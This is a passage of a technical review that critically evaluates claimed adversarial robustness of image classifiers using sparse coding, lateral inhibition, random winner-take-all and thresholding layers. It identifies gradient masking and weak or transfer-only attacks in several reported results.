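| PGD | Plain | 86.6% | 38.2% | 14.7% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
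| PGD | LCANet | 93.9% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| PGD | LCANet++ | 95.0% | 58.8% | 58.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |

Adding a single LCA layer made the network much easier to attack. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, the network with the LCA layer was 2.8% accurate, compared with 38.2% for the plain network, although it was more accurate on clean recordings. This agrees with the failure of LCANets on video and with Luther and Seung's finding that a sparse code can greatly amplify certain small changes.

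With two LCA layers, accuracy under PGD was 58.8% at the same budget. But the other results in the two LCANet++ rows show standard signs of gradient masking. At ε = 0.03, the network scored 56.7% under PGD but only 41.4% under FGSM, which is normally the weaker attack. Tripling the budget from 0.01 to 0.03 also lowered accuracy under PGD by only 2.1 points. The true robust accuracy at ε = 0.03 is therefore at most 41.4%, and probably lower, since PGD may have succeeded on some recordings where FGSM failed.

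Poor attack settings could be part of the explanation. The plain network also did slightly better under PGD than under FGSM at ε = 0.03, and Dibbo and colleagues don't give the number of steps or the step size. Still, the same attack reduced the single-layer network to 0.5%, so the gradients seem to have been usable through one LCA layer but not through two. One possible cause is the high threshold, since only active units pass gradients back. If an early step of the attack silences the units that carried the useful gradient, later steps have little gradient to follow.

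Several tests would help settle the matter:

- starting PGD from the FGSM result, which guarantees an accuracy no higher than FGSM's, and trying several step sizes and random starting points
- counting the recordings for which the gradient is exactly zero
- computing perturbations on a copy of the network with a lower λ, where more units are active, and applying them to the original
- running a gradient-free attack with many queries
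- raising the budget until accuracy reaches zero

The paper's own black-box test can't replace these. The attacker trained a substitute model on the target's outputs, then used perturbations crafted on the substitute to attack the target. At ε = 0.05, accuracy was 86.0% for the plain network, 88.0% for the LCANet and 90.5% for the LCANet++. Under Gaussian noise of the same nominal size, accuracy was 85.6%, 88.3% and 90.0%, respectively. The transferred perturbations did about as much damage as noise, even to the plain network, which FGSM had reduced to 1.7% accuracy at a smaller budget.

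It is also unclear how much of the benefit would remain in a larger network, because Dibbo and colleagues reported white-box attacks only for the small networks. With background noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels, two LCA layers raised the small network's accuracy from 69.2% to 76.8%, while LCA layers in the first block of a ResNet18 raised that network's accuracy only from 84.7% to 85.3%.

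### SDNet and the choice of λ at test time

Dai and colleagues scaled sparse coding layers to ImageNet. Their SDNet-18 is a ResNet-18 whose first convolutional layer is replaced by a convolutional sparse coding layer. Unlike an LCANet, SDNet-18 learns the layer's dictionary from labels, together with the rest of the network. After each update, the training program rescales every atom to length 1.

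The layer runs two iterations of FISTA, a faster version of ISTA whose momentum starts only at the third iteration and so is never used. The code starts at zero, so the units inhibit one another only in the second iteration. Running only two iterations makes the layer fast, but its code may be far from the settled code on which the arguments about competition depend. SDNet-18 reached 69.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.0% for ResNet-18, and processed 1,800 images per second in training, compared with 2,100. An earlier sparse coding network by Sun, Nasrabadi and Tran had reached 70.4% but processed only 51 images per second.

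Dai and colleagues trained the network with λ = 0.1 and raised λ at test time when the images were noisy, in line with the stability theorems. To choose the value, they added noise of various strengths to the training images, found the best λ for each strength, and fitted a line to predict it from the size of the residual, the part of the layer's input that the code does not reconstruct. Using this method requires knowing the type of noise but not its strength. Averaged over five strengths of Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 44.4% for ResNet-18, 50.6% for SDNet-18 with λ = 0.1 and 64.9% for SDNet-18 with the adjusted λ.

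Against PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, tuning λ raised SDNet-18's accuracy from 0.11% (at λ = 0.1) to 35.18%. But the perturbations were computed on the network with λ = 0.1, and λ was changed afterwards. The attacker didn't know the new value, so the 35.18% measures accuracy under a transfer attack between two versions of the same network.

The order matters because raising λ after the attack can undo part of it. Suppose the atoms are orthogonal and the attack raises an atom's match from 0.05 to 0.15. At λ = 0.1, this activates the unit with an output of 0.05. If the defender then raises λ to 0.5, the unit's output returns to zero. An attacker who knew that λ was 0.5 would instead target atoms with matches above or close to 0.5.

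Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Structural Prior*, repeated the test with an adaptive PGD attack on a version of SDNet-18 with sparse coding in every convolutional layer. Tuning λ again helped with noise, raising accuracy at the highest noise level from 23.8% to 33.4%, but accuracy under attack fell close to zero at every λ they tried.

| Network | PGD computed at λ = 0.1 (Dai and colleagues) | Adaptive PGD (Hou and colleagues) |
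|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| SDNet-18, λ = 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| SDNet-18, tuned λ | 35.18% | 0.13% |

The networks replace different numbers of layers, so the columns aren't exactly comparable. But Dai and colleagues found that replacing all the layers hardly changed clean accuracy, and doing so seems unlikely to remove 35 points of real robustness.

Dai and colleagues also reported 62.80% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5, after tuning λ for that budget. This attack had the same flaw and was probably weak as well, because it left even the undefended ResNet-18 with 29.47% accuracy. In tests by Hou and colleagues, an attack with a smaller ℓ2 budget of 0.4 reduced a sparse coding network's accuracy to 3.31%.

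The accuracy of Hou and colleagues' sparse coding network fell from 93.4% on clean images to 59.3% at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 12.6% at 2/255 and 1.7% at 3/255. A test at 8/255 alone would therefore miss any modest advantage over an ordinary network at these smaller budgets.

### Absolute errors in place of squared ones

Hou and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to the squared reconstruction error, which lets a few large deviations strongly influence the code. They replaced it with the sum of absolute errors. Clean accuracy dropped to 83.3%, but accuracy under PGD rose from 12.6% to 37.8% at 2/255 and from 0.3% to 8.1% at 4/255. At 8/255 it was only 0.2%.

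Some of the gain at small budgets may come from masked gradients. To handle absolute errors, the solver divides each entry r of the residual by roughly twice its own size, so that what enters the next step is

r / (2(|r| + c))

where c is a small constant, 0.001 in their experiments. This is close to ½ for any clearly positive r and close to −½ for any clearly negative one. Its slope is c / (2(|r| + c)²), which is 500 at r = 0 but only 0.05 at r = 0.1. The function is therefore nearly a switch, much like the saturated sigmoids that stopped gradient attacks on earlier networks.

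Hou and colleagues derive the same slope in a theorem about one solver step and interpret its small size as robustness to outliers. A small slope limits the effect of a tiny change in r, but a change that reverses the sign of r still moves the output from one plateau to the other. A BPDA attack that substitutes the slope of the squared-error version would show how much of the gain remains.

### Newer sparse coding layers

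Work on newer layers has focused on speed and resistance to noise. Kasenbacher and colleagues use a convolutional network to predict a good starting state for the LCA, which then needs far fewer iterations. They report sparser codes and better classification of noisy images. They also cite LCANets as evidence of state-of-the-art robustness to adversarial attacks, but don't mention the white-box failure.

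Attacking their design would take more care than attacking an LCANet. It uses a hard threshold, which passes a state above λ unchanged, so with λ = 0.5 a unit's output jumps from 0 to 0.5 when its state crosses the threshold. As in a winner-take-all layer, the gradient leaves out the jump. The hard threshold also makes the minimization non-convex, so the final code can depend on where the search started. The starting state depends on the image, so the attacker has to differentiate through the predictor as well as the LCA.

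In *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation* (September 2026), Qin, Liu and colleagues let each layer learn its own λ. They derive a recursion for the derivative of the code with respect to λ. It has the same form as the recursion for the pixels, except that the direct term is the change in the threshold. After training, the method can adjust λ to a new kind of corruption using 100 unlabeled images. With sparse coding in every layer, the network reached 97.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95.5% for ResNet-18. Under Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 54.0% before the adjustment and 68.3% after it.

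Qin and colleagues tested only noise. As with SDNet, PGD perturbations computed before λ is adjusted would be a transfer attack. A white-box attacker would compute them with the adjusted λ, or differentiate through the adjustment if the attacked images help set λ.

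## Do these layers add robustness on top of adversarial training?

An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has almost no accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so any layer that hampers the attack looks like a large improvement. Adversarially trained networks keep roughly half to three quarters of their accuracy at the same perturbation size. A layer added to one of them has to improve on that, and the comparison is fair only if the networks with and without it have similar clean accuracy, size and training data and face equally strong attacks.

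Changes unrelated to the layer can easily add a few points of robust accuracy. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained several plain WideResNets, the usual networks for this task. A narrow one reached 58.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a wider one reached 61.6%. Training the wider one for longer, with 20 million synthetic images instead of one million, raised its accuracy to 64.4%. Clean accuracy matters too, because adversarial training gives up some of it for robustness, and a layer may only shift that balance.

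The layer also affects adversarial training itself. If its gradients are misleading, PGD generates weak adversarial examples for the network to train on, as happened with thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all.

### Sparse coding and push-pull layers

LCANets trained on clean images failed under white-box PGD, but Teti reports that a sparse coding front end significantly increased the robustness of adversarially trained networks to corruptions and attacks. Teti compared adversarially trained LCA and standard versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

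Adversarial training could teach the later layers to ignore the directions in which the code is most fragile, which is a plausible reason why the combination could work when the layer alone does not. In the earlier example of two nearly identical pen strokes, the code's sensitivity did no harm as long as the next layer gave both units equal weights. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, but in adversarial training the attack searches for shifts that exploit unequal weights, and the weight updates then reduce the effect of those shifts. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

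A convincing evaluation would need exact gradients through the LCA iterations and a transfer attack from the matching network without the front end. An entry on the RobustBench leaderboard shows why the transfer attack matters. It adds a neural ODE block to an adversarially trained WideResNet. Like the LCA, the block follows a differential equation towards an equilibrium. The block raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.6% to 71.3%, but accuracy fell to 64.2% when evaluators added perturbations computed on the original network, so the block had made the network slightly less robust.

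There is less evidence for push-pull layers. The bachelor's thesis *Robust training using a push-pull inhibition layer for adversarial robustness* (Navarro Di Pasquale, 2022) combined such a layer with adversarial training and tested it against several attacks. It concludes that the layer's resistance to ordinary corruption extends to adversarial examples, and that with further research the layer may become a general-purpose defense. The layer is continuous and deterministic, so PGD should get usable gradients from it. But its averaging step makes each unit depend on a larger patch of the image, so a good control would be an adversarially trained network with larger filters in its first layer.

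### Random winners

The largest reported gain comes from local winner-take-all layers that choose their winners at random. In *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021) trained WideResNet-34 networks of three widths on PGD examples and compared them with published results for the same architectures with rectifiers and the same kind of adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a budget of 8/255.

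| Width | Activation | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | PGD on the DLR loss, 20 draws averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rectifiers | 74.0% | 49.2% | – | – |
| 1 | Random winners | 87.0% | 81.9% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| 5 | Rectifiers | 84.0% | 54.4% | – | – |
| 5 | Random winners | 91.9% | 83.4% | 81.2% | 77.7% |
| 10 | Rectifiers | 85.4% | 55.8% | – | – |
| 10 | Random winners | 92.3% | 84.3% | 82.6% | 79.0% |

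If these figures were right, this would be one of the most important results in the field. The 82.6% is about nine points above the best known robust accuracy on RobustBench, which a much larger network reached by training with 300 million synthetic images, whereas Panousis and colleagues used no extra data.

The rise in clean accuracy is also suspicious. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust networks averaged 7.6 points less accuracy on clean images. Random winners recovered about seven points of clean accuracy in the widest network. A weak training attack would explain this, because training on nearly harmless perturbations should reduce clean accuracy very little.

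The last column of the table comes from an attack partly adapted to the layer. At every step, it averages the gradient over 20 random draws of the winners. Accuracy in the two wider networks was about 3.6 points lower than under the full AutoAttack, a drop that Panousis and colleagues considered negligible. But 20 draws may be far too few. In the earlier example of a noisy derivative, averaging 400 draws gave the right sign about 98% of the time, but averaging 20 gives it only 67% of the time. Until someone repeats the attack with hundreds of draws, the result is little help in judging how robust these networks are.

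### MeanSparse

Amini and colleagues (2024) left training alone and added a thresholding step to networks that were already robust. Their method, MeanSparse, measures the mean μ of each feature channel over the training data. Where an activation a is close to that mean, the step replaces it:

z = μ if |a − μ| ≤ T, and a otherwise

The threshold T is a multiple of the channel's standard deviation. Amini and colleagues argue that small deviations from the mean contribute little to accuracy but carry much of an adversarial perturbation. The sparsity is around the mean instead of zero, and the units don't inhibit one another.

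Suppose μ is 1 and T is 0.3. If an attacker raises an activation from 1 to 1.2, the output stays at 1. This protects against small changes, but the derivative is also zero from 0.7 to 1.3, so PGD has no gradient to follow toward 1.31, where the whole change would get through. The step can even amplify a perturbation. Moving an activation from 1.29 to 1.31 changes the output from 1 to 1.31, about 15 times the change in the activation.

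Amini and colleagues reported accuracy under AutoAttack, whose gradient-free Square attack gives some protection against masking. A more direct test is a BPDA attack that ignores the threshold on the backward pass, so that units inside the flat range also contribute to the gradient. RobustBench gives results for AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with BPDA, and RobustBench does the same for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes:

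| Dataset and base network | Base network | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse appeared to add 1.0 to 2.1 points of robust accuracy, but under the adapted attack all three networks were 0.4 to 2.1 points less robust with it than without it. This is the best-controlled comparison available for any of these layers, because the base network's trained weights stay the same and clean accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points.

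BPDA lowered the accuracy of the MeanSparse networks by 2.2 to 3.1 points. These networks faced more attacks than the base networks did, but extra attacks usually make little difference to ordinary adversarially trained networks. For the CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench that were tested with an additional targeted attack, accuracy fell by at most 0.13 points. Most of the MeanSparse drop, which Square was too weak to reveal, must therefore come from gradients that the threshold had hidden.

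Some thresholds may be less prone to this problem. The soft threshold in sparse coding, for instance, has no jump. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) treated the soft threshold as the identity on the backward pass and found that robustness stayed stable. It also found that computed gradients matched estimates from small changes in the input. This match is weaker evidence, because a correct gradient can still be useless, as the zero derivative inside MeanSparse's flat range is.

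*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (June 2026) uses a plug-in layer to strengthen some activations and weaken others in adversarially trained networks. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reports 4.99 points higher accuracy against its attacks combined and modestly lower clean accuracy. Its main comparison uses FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack. MeanSparse had also gained under AutoAttack, so the new method should also be tested with gradients that bypass its added step.

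### The current reference results

The best known robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images. The WideResNet-94-16 in the first row of the MeanSparse table achieved this with large-scale adversarial training and no added defensive layer. Progress on the leaderboard has stalled. Bunzel found in July 2026 that none of its 98 robust CIFAR-10 models was newer than 2024.

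*VanillaBench* ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy, so Bunzel names MeanSparse, at 75.28%, as the most robust. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, which puts MeanSparse second and another MeanSparse network seventh. These two are the only entries in the top ten that use this kind of sparsity, and none of the ten relies on divisive normalization, lateral inhibition or sparse coding. A k-winners-take-all network is near the bottom, with 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.4% after 30 restarts of Square and another run of PGD.

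The leaderboard's rules partly explain this absence. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) accepts only defenses that generally have nonzero gradients, make no random choices and don't run an optimization loop when they classify an image. The second condition excludes layers that choose winners at random, and the third excludes networks that solve a sparse coding problem for each image. Croce and colleagues adopted the rules because defenses that break them often obstruct gradient attacks without making the network much more robust. A missing entry therefore means that a layer has not gone through the standard comparison, and isn't evidence that it failed.

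The strongest recent result outside the leaderboard also comes from a layer placed before an adversarially trained network. Stalder and colleagues added random noise to the image and then applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar color. This is smoothing, not inhibition. They ran AutoAttack in its standard form and in a version that averages gradients over the random noise:

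| Network | Without the front end | With it, AutoAttack | With it, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WideResNet-28-10, longer training | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

The adapted attack removed between a quarter and a little over half of each gain. Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack that computes perturbations on filtered images without the noise. The front end still helped against this attack, but its advantage no longer grew at larger perturbation budgets, and they attribute the earlier growth to gradient masking. For the largest network, a gain of 1.6 points remains under averaged gradients, but clean accuracy is 2.9 points lower. They trained this network with a third as much synthetic data as the published baseline, which accounts for some of that loss and may have limited its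 robustness. It reached 73.00%, slightly below the leading network's 73.71%, with about a third of the training computation.

Stalder and colleagues observed that the front end helped less as networks grew and trained for longer. They suggest that large networks may learn similar transformations on their own. The same could happen with a sparse coding or push-pull layer, so a gain on a ResNet-18 may not carry over to today's leading networks.

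### Large transformers and vision-language models

No published study seems to have tested divisive normalization, lateral inhibition or sparse coding layers as adversarial defenses in vision-language models, which process images together with text, or in adversarially trained vision transformers with a billion or more parameters.

The closest result is from Bunzel's comparison, where a Swin-L (a vision transformer with about 200 million parameters) with MeanSparse reached 62.12% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. AutoAttack missed the masking in the CIFAR networks, so this figure may also be too high. Scale has improved robustness more than any layer of this kind. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet for a one-billion-parameter model adversarially trained on a billion images.
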